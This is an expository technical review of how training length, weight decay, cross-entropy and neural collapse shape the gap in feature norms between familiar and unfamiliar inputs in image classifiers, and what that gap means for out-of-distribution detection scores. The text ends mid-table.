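# How training length, weight decay and closed-set accuracy shape the norm gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs

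## Feature norms and how they are used to flag unfamiliar inputs

An image classifier is a neural network that sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes. Just before giving its answer, it turns each picture into a list of numbers called the feature vector. Pictures of the classes in the training data tend to get longer feature vectors than other pictures. An ordinary classifier always picks one of its classes, even for a picture that belongs to none of them, so a short feature vector can serve as a warning. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, found that an untrained network gives all images vectors of similar length, and that training then lengthens the vectors of the known classes much more than the rest. When does this difference appear, and how much does it depend on the length of training, the training settings and the classifier's accuracy?

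Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018), in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, found that in a small network trained on handwritten digits, characters from the Devanagari script often had shorter feature vectors than the digits. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, saw the same pattern on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and on a collection of bird species. *DAVIS* (2026) bases a new detector on this pattern. But *Mahalanobis++* (2025) reports exceptions, in which natural photographs from outside the training classes tend to have longer feature vectors than those of the training classes.

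### The feature vector and the logit

Call the feature vector of one input h. Its Euclidean length, the feature norm ‖h‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The last stage of the network is a linear classifier, which holds one weight vector wⱼ for each class j. The classifier multiplies the matching entries of wⱼ and h and adds up the products, and the sum is the logit zⱼ, the raw score for that class. Many networks also add a constant to each logit, the bias. Vaze and colleagues left it out of their analysis so that the geometry would be easier to read, and the formulas below leave it out too. The logit then splits exactly into three factors, as *Feature Incay for Representation Regularization* (2017) writes it:

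zⱼ = ‖wⱼ‖ × ‖h‖ × cos θⱼ

Here θⱼ is the angle between the feature vector and the weight vector of class j. A logit can be large because the weight vector is long, the feature vector is long, or the angle between them is small. The feature norm multiplies every class's logit by the same factor, so it doesn't affect which class has the largest logit.

A feature vector of length zero gives a logit of zero for every class, so the network favors no class. A long feature vector can also give zero logits if it is orthogonal to all the weight vectors, and there are usually many such directions. One network of Vaze and colleagues had 128 features and six classes. Its six weight vectors span at most six dimensions, so the feature vector can grow in at least 122 other dimensions without changing any logit. The feature norm and the largest logit are therefore related, but the norm can be large while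 the largest logit is small.

### Softmax, cross-entropy and the training settings

The network uses the softmax function, pⱼ = exp(zⱼ) / Σₖ exp(zₖ), to turn logits into probabilities, which are all positive and sum to 1. In the example below, three classes have weight vectors of length 1, and an input's feature vector has cosines of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2 with them. In the table, only the feature norm changes, and the direction of the feature vector stays fixed.

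| Feature norm | Logits | Largest softmax output | Loss if the first class is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4, 2, 1 | 0.844 | 0.170 |
| 10 | 8, 4, 2 | 0.980 | 0.021 |
| 20 | 16, 8, 4 | 0.9997 | 0.0003 |

Doubling the feature norm doubles every logit, but the largest softmax probability barely rises once it is close to 1. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2022) proved in *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization* that multiplying all logits by a number above 1 leaves the predicted class unchanged and never lowers its softmax probability. As an example of saturation, they show a familiar and an unfamiliar image that both received a top probability of 1.0 from the same network.

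The last column of the table gives the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the average loss. In the table, the loss keeps falling as the feature vector gets longer, even though the prediction is correct from the first row.

Training runs in small steps, each on a batch of images, and one pass through the whole training set is an epoch. The learning rate sets how far the weights move at each step. Weight decay pulls the weights towards zero. With learning rate η and decay strength λ, a plain gradient step first multiplies each weight by 1 − ηλ and then applies the correction from the loss. Wei and colleagues used a typical recipe for CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images. They trained for 200 epochs in batches of 128, which gives about 390 steps per epoch. They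 set λ to 0.0005 and started with a learning rate of 0.1, which they cut tenfold at epochs 80 and 140. The decay factor is therefore initially 0.99995 per step. Weight decay acts directly only on the weights, so any effect it has on the feature norm is indirect.

### Three familiarity scores

A detector computes a score for each input, and accepts the input as familiar if the score reaches a threshold and rejects it otherwise. Three scores matter most here, and all work on a trained network without retraining.

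The feature norm score is ‖h‖. The maximum logit score (MLS) is the largest logit, and the maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the largest softmax output. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed MSP as a simple baseline.

*Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) uses MLS because MSP works poorly when there are many similar classes. If a photograph clearly shows a dog and the list contains several similar breeds, the network splits its probability among them, and MSP drops even though the picture is familiar. An input with logits 12, 10 and 0 has an MSP of 0.88, and one with logits 4, 1 and 1 has an MSP of 0.91, so MSP ranks the second as more familiar. MLS is 12 for the first and 4 for the second, so it ranks the first as more familiar.

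*Decoupling MaxLogit for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zhang and Xiang, 2023) shows that the logarithm of MSP is exactly the largest logit minus log Σₖ exp(zₖ). Taking the logarithm does not change the order of the inputs. The subtracted term grows with the feature norm, so it removes much of what the norm contributes. Vaze and colleagues write that softmax cancels the magnitude information, which is a little too strong, since the table above shows MSP still rising with the norm when the direction stays fixed. MSP does lose most of its sensitivity to the norm once it gets close to 1, and it does not reflect any increase that all logits share.

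MLS also depends on the direction of the feature vector. Zhang and Xiang point out that the weight vectors of the different classes end training with almost the same length, so MLS is roughly proportional to the feature norm times the largest cosine. The feature norm score leaves out the cosine, so it doesn't depend on particular classes. In *Understanding the Feature Norm for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Park, Chai and colleagues (2023) argue that the norm alone can indicate familiarity because it equals the maximum logit of a classifier hidden inside the network layer, and so separates inputs in the same way that a classifier's confidence does. If they are right, the score should also work in networks trained without labels.

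### The detection tasks and their measures

Two research fields test these scores. In open-set recognition, the network must classify images of the known classes and reject images of classes that were absent from training. A standard test trains on six CIFAR-10 classes and uses the other four as unknowns. Out-of-distribution detection covers any input from a different source than the training data. A typical test trains on all of CIFAR-10 and then presents house numbers or textures. Wang and colleagues describe open-set recognition as mainly concerned with new categories, and out-of-distribution detection with changes in the appearance of the images. The two fields overlap, however. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) places both in one framework with three related problems, and *OpenOOD* (2022), a shared benchmark, notes that they are converging.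 The distinction still matters when comparing results, because a house number differs from a photograph of a cat in many low-level ways, while an unseen species of bird may differ from a known one only in the colour of its feet.

Both fields rely on the same two measures, AUROC and FPR95. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen familiar input scores higher than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking, and no threshold is needed to compute it. FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar inputs the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar inputs, so lower is better.

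By these measures, the choice of score matters little on small problems and a good deal on large ones. Hendrycks and colleagues found average AUROCs of 0.901 for MSP and 0.902 for MLS in a CIFAR-10 setting, but 0.760 and 0.858 for a network trained on the 365 scene classes of Places365. Vaze and colleagues also found that MLS beat MSP, and reported that the feature norm alone did remarkably well in their six-class network. But in Zhang and Xiang's wider network, trained on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 and tested against six other image collections, the feature norm had an AUROC of only 0.569, compared with 0.810 for MLS and 0.818 for the largest cosine alone. The two experiments used different networks, classes and test images, so comparing them cannot isolate the cause of the difference, but it does show that the feature norm is not a reliable detector in every classifier.

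Closed-set accuracy is accuracy on the known classes. Vaze and colleagues found that it rises with AUROC, but Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) found in *One Model, Many Behaviors* that this link weakens and turns slightly negative under more advanced training recipes.

### Why a larger gap need not mean better detection

The norm gap is the mean feature norm of familiar test inputs minus the mean for unfamiliar ones. Separability, measured by AUROC, is how well a score ranks inputs from one group above those from the other. A wider gap does not always mean a higher AUROC, so a plot of the two means moving apart can be mistaken for evidence that a detector is improving.

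Suppose familiar inputs have norms with mean 20, unfamiliar inputs have norms with mean 12, and both follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 4. If we draw one input at random from each group, the familiar norm minus the unfamiliar norm is normally distributed with mean 8 and standard deviation √(4² + 4²), about 5.66. The AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive, which is Φ(8 / 5.66) ≈ 0.92, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The other rows of the table are calculated the same way.

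| Case | Familiar mean | Unfamiliar mean | Standard deviation | Norm gap | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20 | 12 | 4 | 8 | 0.92 | 36% |
| Every norm doubled | 40 | 24 | 8 | 16 | 0.92 | 36% |
| Larger gap, more spread | 30 | 18 | 8 | 12 | 0.86 | 56% |
| Smaller gap, little spread | 10 | 7 | 1 | 3 | 0.98 | 9% |

Doubling every norm doubles the gap but leaves the ranking unchanged. In the third case the gap is 50% larger than at the starting point, but detection is clearly worse because the two groups overlap more. In the last case the gap has shrunk to 3, but detection is the best of the four. Detection depends only on the size of the gap relative to the spread. The spread also changes, partly because the training features of each class bunch together late in training, a pattern called neural collapse.

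Real feature norms need not follow a normal distribution, and the two groups need not have equal spread, so the formula is only a guide. AUROC assumes neither, since it depends only on the order of the scores. For example, Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit classifier gave random noise an average top probability of 91%, but MSP still separated the noise from real digits with an AUROC of 0.90 because the digits mostly scored even higher.

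The same problem of scale arises when comparing networks. Before comparing the feature norms of four networks with identical architecture, *Mahalanobis++* divides each network's norms by their average.

The absolute size of the norms matters once the threshold is fixed. At the starting point in the table, a threshold of 13.4 accepts 95% of familiar inputs and 36% of unfamiliar ones. If further training doubled every norm and the threshold stayed at 13.4, the detector would accept about 91% of unfamiliar inputs, even though AUROC would be unchanged. The usual remedy is to reset the threshold after training, using the finished network's norms on familiar data. *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* (2026) avoids this step in an image encoder trained without labels. It compares each image's feature norm with the length distribution of a random vector with 256 independent standard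 normal entries, which centres on about 16, and flags images with improbably small norms.

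## How the gap opens during training

### Tracking the norms epoch by epoch

To find out when the gap appears, Vaze and colleagues recorded feature norms throughout training. Their network, VGG32, has nine convolution layers, which slide small filters across the image, and averages the last layer's output into 128 features. They trained it on six CIFAR-10 classes with a weight decay of λ = 0.0001 and kept the other four classes as unknowns. They also trained a version with only two features so they could plot each image's feature vector as a point on a plane. For both versions they tracked the mean feature norm of test images, separately for known and unknown classes, and the mean length of the classifier's weight vectors.

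The mean norms for the known and unknown classes started at similar values, but the known-class mean grew much more, both with 128 features and with two. The weight vectors also got longer, even though weight decay shrank them a little at every step. The mean norms stayed below 10 throughout the 200 epochs.

For the two-feature network, the paper gives accuracy and AUROC at three points in training:

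| Epoch | Closed-set accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 77.4% | 0.797 |
| 50 | 83.6% | 0.832 |
| 200 | 95.4% | 0.913 |

The norm gap and the separability grew together here, and most of the AUROC improvement came after epoch 50. Accuracy rose over the same period, so we cannot determine from the table whether longer feature vectors, a better classifier or both improved detection.

For the 128-feature network, Vaze and colleagues plotted the AUROC of all three familiarity scores over the epochs, and they prefer MLS to MSP partly because of this plot. A run with the same weight decay finished with an accuracy of 95.95% and an AUROC of 0.895. MSP's disadvantage is sometimes less visible. In *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, Dietterich and Guyer (2022) trained a different architecture, DenseNet, on six CIFAR-10 classes, using five random choices of classes. The average AUROC was 0.883 for MLS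 and 0.878 for MSP, a difference far smaller than the standard deviation of about 0.03 between the choices of classes.

Wei and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 and plotted the mean length of the logit vector at each epoch, both for CIFAR-10 images and for photographs of house numbers, which the network never trained on. Both means kept rising, so the outputs for unfamiliar images grow as well. The plot does not measure feature norms directly, because the length of the logit vector also depends on the classifier's weights and on the angles between the features and those weights.

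Huang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Space Singularity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained a small network on handwritten digits and used pictures of clothing as unfamiliar inputs. Before training, the feature vectors of both groups lay close to a single point. The digit vectors then moved away from it faster than the clothing vectors, and the two groups soon separated. Huang and colleagues measured the distance from that point, which matches the feature norm only if the point is close to the origin.

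### How cross-entropy changes the length of a feature vector

The loss for one input is −z_c + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), where c is the correct class. Suppose we multiply all the logits by a factor s. Without a bias in the classifier, making the feature vector s times as long has exactly this effect. Differentiating the loss with respect to s, at s = 1, gives

Σⱼ pⱼ zⱼ − z_c

The sum is the average of the logits, weighted by their softmax probabilities. If the correct class's logit is larger than this average, the result is negative, and a longer feature vector lowers the loss. If it is smaller, a shorter feature vector lowers the loss.

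For logits of 4, 1 and 0, the softmax probabilities are 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017, and the average logit weighted by these probabilities is 3.79. If the first class is correct, lengthening the vector changes the loss at a rate of 3.79 − 4 = −0.21, a slight improvement. If the second class is correct, the rate is 3.79 − 1 = +2.79, so the loss rises about 13 times as fast as it fell in the first case. The table shows both rates when we scale the same logits down or up.

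| Factor s | Logits | Rate if the first class is correct | Rate if the second class is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2, 0.5, 0 | −0.89 | +2.11 |
| 1 | 4, 1, 0 | −0.21 | +2.79 |
| 2 | 8, 2, 0 | −0.009 | +2.99 |

Cross-entropy favors longer vectors for training inputs that the model classifies correctly and confidently, and shorter vectors for its confident mistakes. As the logits grow, the pressure to lengthen fades almost to nothing, while the pressure to shorten gets slightly stronger.

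A longer vector can lower the loss even when the network picks the wrong class. Suppose six classes have logits 2, 1.9, 0, 0, 0 and 0, and the second class is correct. The weighted average is 1.52, so the rate is −0.38 and lengthening the vector lowers the loss. This happens because the correct class is a close second, and scaling up the logits takes probability away from the four classes at zero. The inward pull applies to inputs whose correct class has a logit below the weighted average, usually because the network strongly favors another class.

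Training can also change a feature vector's direction. The full gradient of the loss with respect to the feature vector is Σⱼ pⱼ wⱼ − w_c, which has one component along the vector and one perpendicular to it. The feature vector of a misclassified training image can therefore shrink at first, turn towards the weight vector of its class, and grow once the network classifies the image correctly.

Vaze and colleagues explain their plots with a version of this argument. The loss falls when the known classes' feature vectors and the weight vectors get longer, but for a hard training example it also falls when the logits of the wrong classes shrink. They argue that with two features the only way to shrink these logits is to shorten the feature vector, but turning the vector can lower them too. With 128 features and six classes, a feature vector can also stay long without raising the wrong logits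 if it points in one of the many directions that do not affect any logit. The loss alone therefore does not force hard examples to have short vectors in the larger network, although the experiments found the gap there too.

The same rates also determine the overall scale of the logits, which the network can increase for all inputs at once by lengthening its weight vectors. Suppose every training input has the logits 4, 1 and 0, and the correct class is the first for some inputs and the second for the rest, which the network misclassifies. The rates average to zero when the network misclassifies about 7% of the inputs. With fewer mistakes, larger logits lower the average loss, and with more, smaller logits do. The scale therefore has a balance point as long as the network makes such mistakes on its training data. Once it makes none, every rate is negative and there is no balance point.

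### Growth after training error reaches zero

Without weight decay, a network that classifies every training image correctly can always lower its loss further by making its logits larger. This growth slows down because the gradient shrinks. When the margin m between the correct class's logit and the largest other logit is large, the loss for that input and the size of its gradient are both roughly exp(−m).

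If training increases the margin at a rate equal to this gradient, then dm/dt = exp(−m). Starting from m = 0, the solution is m = log(1 + t). The margin reaches 6.9 at t = 1,000, 7.6 at t = 2,000 and 9.2 at t = 10,000. Each tenfold increase in training time adds about 2.3, the natural logarithm of ten.

In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) studied a linear classifier trained on fixed features. They proved that if the classifier can separate the training classes perfectly and the learning rate is small enough, its weights grow in proportion to log t, where t is the number of training steps, while the loss falls roughly as 1/t. The weights approach the direction with the largest possible margin for their length, but the remaining difference shrinks only about as fast as 1/log t.

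The theorem does not cover a deep network in which all the layers change together, so Soudry and colleagues also trained one on CIFAR-10 without weight decay, for up to 4,000 epochs. They recorded the norm of the final weight layer:

| Epoch | Training error | Norm of the last weight layer | Validation error | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4% | 13.6 | 12.4% | 0.52 |
| 100 | 1.2% | 16.5 | 10.4% | 0.55 |
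| 200 | 0.6% | 19.6 | 11.1% | 0.77 |
| 400 | 0.07% | 20.3 | 9.1% | 0.77 |
| 2,000 | 0% | 25.9 | 8.92% | 1.01 |
| 4,000 | 0% | 27.5 | 8.9% | 1.18 |

The norm grew by 6.7 as training lengthened eightfold, from 50 to 400 epochs, and by 7.2 as it lengthened tenfold, from 400 to 4,000. This growth was roughly logarithmic, although the steps in between were uneven, and it continued long after the training error had reached zero.

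The last two columns show that validation error fell during this growth, but validation loss more than doubled. Soudry and colleagues explain that scaling up the logits raises the loss on images that the network still misclassifies. For a training image, that rising loss would produce a strong inward pull. Validation images don't influence training, so their wrong logits grow along with all the others.

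Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, extended the theory to deep networks in which all layers train. A network is homogeneous of order L if multiplying all its weights by a positive number c multiplies its outputs by c^L. Convolutional and fully connected networks with ReLU or LeakyReLU activations and no bias terms have this property, with L equal to the number of layers. Once the training loss is low enough to guarantee that every training image is classified correctly, the norm of all the weights taken together grows as (log t)^(1/L), where t is training time.

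The weight norm grows only as (log t)^(1/L), but the layers multiply one another, so the logits scale as its Lth power and grow as log t. The feature vector comes out of the first L − 1 layers, so its norm should grow as (log t)^((L−1)/L) once the direction of the weights has settled. With ten layers the exponent is 0.9, and the feature norm grows almost as fast as the logits.

These results describe training without weight decay, but Vaze and colleagues used weight decay. It shrinks the weights in proportion to their size while the gradient keeps fading, so it must eventually stop the weights from growing. The logarithm is therefore a guide to their growth only before that point.

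### From training images to unfamiliar images

The explanation so far covers only images that contribute to the loss. To extend it to unfamiliar images, which do not, Vaze and colleagues assume that the network will probably process images of new classes the way it processes hard, uncertain training examples, and so give them short vectors.

Some evidence supports the comparison with hard examples. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Multiple Semantic Label Representations* (2018) plots the average length of a network's output vectors over the training epochs. The vectors were much shorter for wrongly classified images than for correctly classified ones, and they were also short for unfamiliar images. *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks* (2018) uses misclassified familiar images in place of unfamiliar ones to calibrate a detector. But both results describe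 a resemblance in the finished network's outputs, which could have a cause other than a pull on hard training examples.

#### How training moves images that are not in the training set

Huang and colleagues offer a more direct account of what happens to an image outside the training set. Each training step changes weights that all images share, so it moves the feature vector of every image. In simplified notation, the feature vector h(x) of any image x moves at the rate

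dh(x)/dt = − Σₘ K(x, xₘ) gₘ

Here xₘ is a training image, and gₘ is the gradient of the loss with respect to that image's feature vector. K(x, xₘ) measures how similarly the features of the two images respond to changes in the weights. The gradients gₘ don't depend on x, so only K distinguishes a familiar image from an unfamiliar one. If the features of x respond to weight changes very differently from those of all the training images, its K values are small and its feature vector stays close to where it started.

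Huang and colleagues suggest that K, like many standard similarity measures, might shrink as two images become less alike, but they do not prove this for the networks they trained. The formula itself holds for any network trained by plain gradient descent with very small steps.

An unfamiliar image may have a short vector because it resembles hard training images and moves inward with them, or because it resembles no training image much and lags behind while the training images move outward. The plots by epoch fit the second explanation better. In the experiment of Wei and colleagues, the logits of unfamiliar images grew throughout training, whereas a dominant inward pull should have shrunk them. The inward pull also fades once the network classifies all its training images correctly.

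Experiments with a different loss show that a gap can open without any inward pull. *On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning* (Draganov, Vadgama and colleagues, 2025) studies networks that train without labels, by making the output vectors of two altered copies of the same image point in the same direction. The loss depends only on the angles between vectors, so making a vector longer does not reduce it. The gradient on each output vector is at right angles to the vector. If we apply the gradient to the vector itself, a step of size a changes its length from r to √(r² + a²), by Pythagoras, so no step can shorten it. For example, a step of size 1 takes a vector of length 5 to a length of about 5.10.

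Draganov and colleagues argue that images of common kinds receive more of these steps and so end up with longer vectors. They simulated four classes, the largest with about half the data and each of the others about half the size of the one before, and the mean norms of the common classes grew larger during training. They also trained networks on CIFAR-10 for 512 epochs. Test images from CIFAR-10 had only slightly shorter vectors than the training images, while images from CIFAR-100, which has different classes, had much shorter ones. The same pattern appeared when they trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on CIFAR-10.

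*Multiple Semantic Label Representations* also trained its output vectors with a loss based on angles, so the cross-entropy rates above cannot explain why its misclassified images have short vectors. Cross-entropy may well widen the gap in ordinary classifiers, but the gap does not depend on it. Repeated updates in the same direction are enough, since familiar images share them and unfamiliar ones mostly miss them.

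#### The familiarity hypothesis

Dietterich and Guyer propose a related explanation, the familiarity hypothesis, in which detectors that use the maximum logit succeed mainly because unfamiliar images lack the features the network learned to recognize, not because the network detects anything new in them. A classifier trained on dogs and trains has features that respond to fur and to carriages. A picture of a sofa activates few of them strongly, so all its logits stay low.

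The first test of this hypothesis was a count of active features. In the DenseNet trained on six CIFAR-10 classes, images of known classes had on average about 10 features with an activation above 1, and images of new classes had about 6. Fewer strong activations mean a shorter feature vector, which links the hypothesis to the norm gap.

Then they checked whether the missing features describe the object or its background. They trained a classifier on eight kinds of object, using images from ImageNet and from PASCAL VOC, which marks each object's outline, and held out seven other kinds. They blurred only the object in photographs of known classes to find which features depended on it. They then took the held-out photograph with the lowest maximum logit and compared each feature's contribution to that logit with its usual contribution for known objects. Features that normally raise the logit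 when the object is present accounted for a shortfall of 6.23. Features that normally lower the logit, and have low activation when the object is present, accounted for another 1.11. All the other features that respond to the object added 0.18. Across all 857 held-out photographs, the features that normally raise the logit explained nearly all the variation in the score.

If the hypothesis is right, hiding a known object should make it look unfamiliar. The detector was already weak on normal photographs, with an AUROC of 0.671 for separating known from new objects, and blurring the known objects lowered it to 0.540, almost chance. Training on extra classes should also give the network richer features and so improve detection. Adding 80 classes to a network that had to recognize ten CIFAR-100 classes raised the AUROC of MLS from 0.757 to 0.886. The activations as a whole became larger, but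 images of new classes still activated fewer features than images of known classes.

*All Beings Are Equal in Open Set Recognition* (2024) reports a result consistent with the hypothesis in a different setting. For a network trained on handwritten digits, characters from other alphabets were harder than noise to flag as unfamiliar, since they share more features with digits. This result fits the account of Huang and colleagues equally well, because any explanation based on similarity to the training data predicts it.

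The blurring experiment is the strongest evidence here because it links a low score to particular missing features. However, it was done on a trained network and concerns the maximum logit, so it explains why the score is low at the end of training but not how the norms developed.

#### Where the comparison fails

An unfamiliar image can still get a long vector if it shares most of its features with a known class, because the classifier's features respond to it almost as strongly as they would to that class. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls this the "familiarity trap", in which the network confidently mistakes new classes for the training classes they closely resemble. Dietterich and Guyer point out that an image with both a known and a new object will also pass as familiar, because the known object activates all the usual features. They predict that an attacker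 could easily raise the largest logit of an unfamiliar image.

*Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) reports that training forces the network to give its training images long feature vectors, so unseen images tend to have shorter ones. But it notes that images people can't recognize, and images an attacker has altered, can still activate the network's filters strongly.

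Long vectors need not lead to high logits either. *COSTARR* (2025) argues that the classifier's weights dampen many of the features, whatever the image. In its example, the feature vectors of unfamiliar images looked clearly different from those of familiar ones, but applying the weights removed much of the difference. MLS can therefore flag an unfamiliar image that the feature norm misses.

### Why larger weights alone do not improve detection

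The weights grow throughout training, but in a homogeneous network this growth cannot be the cause of the better detection. Multiplying all the weights by c > 1 multiplies the feature norm of every input, familiar or not, by c^(L−1). The norm gap grows but the AUROC stays the same, as in the earlier example of doubled norms. The AUROC of MLS also stays the same, since every logit is multiplied by c^L. Lengthening only the classifier's weight vectors does not even widen the gap, because it leaves the feature norms unchanged.

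The common growth that Wei and colleagues observed can change the order of inputs under MSP, because softmax depends on the scale of the logits, but it cannot change the order under MLS or the feature norm. Suppose one image has the logits 3, 0 and four values of −10, and another has 3.5 and five zeros. The first has an MSP of 0.953 and the second has 0.869, so the first ranks as more familiar. If we multiply all the logits by 4, both MSPs are almost exactly 1, but the second is slightly higher.

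The network of Vaze and colleagues is not homogeneous in this simple sense, because it applies batch normalization after every convolution. This standardizes the mean and spread of each output channel, then multiplies the channel by a learned gain and adds a learned offset. Scaling a convolution's weights therefore doesn't change the features once the normalization has adjusted. But if we multiply the gains and offsets of the last normalization by c, every feature vector becomes c times as long, because the LeakyReLU activation and average that follow preserve this factor, and the ranking is again unchanged.

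To separate the norms of familiar and unfamiliar inputs, training has to strengthen some directions more than others. For example, a network might have one feature that responds to patterns from the training classes and another that responds to edges and colors found in almost any photograph. A familiar image has the feature vector (3, 4) and an unfamiliar one has (0, 5), so both have a norm of 5. If both features double, both norms become 10. If only the first feature doubles, the familiar image's vector becomes (6, 4), with a norm of 7.2, and the unfamiliar image's norm stays at 5.

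Something like this must have happened during training in the two-feature network of Vaze and colleagues. Its AUROC rose from 0.797 at epoch 15 to 0.913 at epoch 200, and uniform growth cannot produce such a rise for MLS or the feature norm.

This selective change becomes slow late in training. Lyu and Li measured it with the normalized margin, the smallest margin on the training set divided by the L-th power of the weight norm, so that growth in scale alone cancels out. In their networks for handwritten digits, the normalized margin kept rising after the training error reached zero, but at a constant learning rate it was still only about 0.00018 after 10,000 epochs. Raising the learning rate as the loss fell brought it to about 0.0012. Much of the late increase in the norm gap at a constant learning rate may therefore come from scale alone.

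## The terminal phase of training and where unfamiliar inputs end up

A network often classifies all its training images correctly long before training ends. The rest of training is called the terminal phase. The training error stays at about zero, but the loss is still slightly positive, so the weights keep changing. The logits can keep growing, and the layout of the feature vectors changes too.

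Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, measured this change in layout. They trained 480 networks on seven image datasets, using three architectures and many learning rates, and studied the network with the lowest test error for each combination of architecture and dataset. Most runs lasted 350 epochs. They counted the terminal phase from 99.9% training accuracy, or 99.6% on ImageNet, because mislabelled images can keep a network from reaching 100%.

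### The four properties of neural collapse

Papyan and colleagues found the same four patterns across these networks and named them neural collapse. Let μ_c be the mean feature vector of the training images in class c, μ_G the mean over all training images, and C the number of classes. The centred class mean is m_c = μ_c − μ_G.

| Property | What happens as training continues | Formula |
|---|---|---|
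| NC1, variability collapse | The training features of each class shrink to their class mean | Σ_W → 0 |
| NC2, equal spacing | The centred class means reach equal lengths and the widest possible equal angles | ‖m_c‖ − ‖m_c′‖ → 0, cos(m_c, m_c′) → −1/(C−1) |
| NC3, alignment | Each class's weight vector points the same way as its centred mean | w_c/‖w_c‖ − m_c/‖m_c‖ → 0 |
| NC4, nearest mean | The network picks the class whose mean is closest to the feature vector | argmax_c (w_c·h + b_c) → argmin_c ‖h − μ_c‖ |

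Σ_W is the within-class covariance, the average of (h − μ_c)(h − μ_c)ᵀ over the training images, and b_c is the bias of class c.

With three classes, the cosine between any two centred class means is −1/2, so they point 120 degrees apart. With ten classes, the angle falls to about 96 degrees. Three centred means of length 4 could be (4, 0), (−2, 3.46) and (−2, −3.46). They add up to zero, so they span only a plane. In general, C centred means span C − 1 dimensions, called the class subspace. In a network with 512 features and three classes, the training features would not vary at all in the other 510 dimensions.

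Kim and Yoon (2026) note in *MahaVar* that real networks rarely reach perfect collapse, and that some don't have enough dimensions for it. A standard vision transformer has 768 feature dimensions, but perfect collapse with the 1,000 ImageNet classes would need 999.

### What collapse implies about feature norms

At full collapse, all training images of a class have the same feature vector, and the centred vectors of all classes have the same length. But the feature norm is the distance from the origin, not from the global mean. With a third dimension added to the three class means above, a global mean of (0, 0, 5) gives every class a norm of 6.4. A global mean of (3, 0, 4), which has the same length, gives the first class a norm of 8.1 and the other two 5.4. The training inputs of all classes therefore approach one common norm only if the global mean is zero or perpendicular to the class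 subspace.

Collapse also doesn't determine that norm. Papyan and colleagues' definition includes a free scale factor, so three class means satisfy it whether each has length 0.01 or 100.

The four properties also don't constrain any input outside the training set. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) confirms the collapse on training images but reports that it fails on test images, using a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 as its example. If familiar test inputs did collapse, the spread of their norms would narrow, which would make them easier to separate from unfamiliar inputs. In the earlier example, the mean norms were 20 and 12 and the standard deviation was 4. If only the familiar spread shrank to 1, the AUROC would rise from 0.92 to 0.97 and the FPR95 would drop from 36% to about 6%, with no change in the norm gap. Most of this improvement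 disappears if the familiar test images keep their spread.

Some of the structure from the terminal phase carries over to unfamiliar inputs. Kim and Yoon took networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, scaled all feature vectors to the same length, and measured the distance from each test image to every class mean. Familiar images were close to one class mean and roughly equally far from the others. Unfamiliar images were comparatively far from all of them.

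#### Can collapse explain the norm gap?

Liu and Qin (2023), in *Detecting Out-of-distribution through the Lens of Neural Collapse*, argue that training pushes familiar features outwards to form an equally spaced arrangement, but nothing pushes unfamiliar features to do the same, so they stay near the origin. They offer this explanation of the norm gap as an alternative to the view that the feature norm reflects a hidden classifier's confidence.

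The free scale factor is a problem for this argument, because equally spaced class means must point in different directions but needn't be long. Cross-entropy makes them long, since larger logits lower the loss on correctly classified images. The argument is more convincing as a claim about direction, because only the training classes have weight vectors to align with.

The detector Liu and Qin built uses both direction and length. Its score is

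cos(w_c, h − μ_G) × ‖w_c‖ + α‖h‖₁

where c is the predicted class and ‖h‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the features. The first term is high when the centred feature vector points towards the weight vector of the predicted class. The constant α sets how much the length counts, and they chose it using images of random noise as stand-ins for unfamiliar inputs.

Liu and Qin included feature length in their detector because detectors based on clustering alone did well on CIFAR-10 but poorly on ImageNet, where scores that reflect feature length did better. Their detector doesn't need full collapse. Early in training, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 already had familiar images closer in angle to their predicted class's weight vector than images of house numbers were. By epoch 50, the detector's AUROC on the house numbers was 0.944, compared with 0.913 for MSP.

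### Feature norms when collapse begins

Rupa (2026), in *Neural Collapse Dynamics*, found that training features were short when collapse began, which is evidence against the idea that collapse itself makes feature vectors long. The networks trained for 200 epochs with cross-entropy and then switched to squared error, which penalizes the squared distance between the logits and a target of 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Weight decay stayed on throughout. Rupa dated the onset of collapse to the first epoch at which the variation within classes fell below 1% of the variation between them, or below 5% for networks that could not reach 1%.

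In a network with five hidden layers trained on handwritten digits, the mean norm of the training features was about 27 at epoch 10. It was about 16 when the cross-entropy phase ended, and 1.06 when collapse began at epoch 310. For a given network and dataset, the norm at onset varied by less than 8% (standard deviation divided by mean) between runs that used the same activation function and the same limit. It differed a good deal between combinations:

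| Dataset | Five-layer network | ResNet-20 |
|---|---|---|
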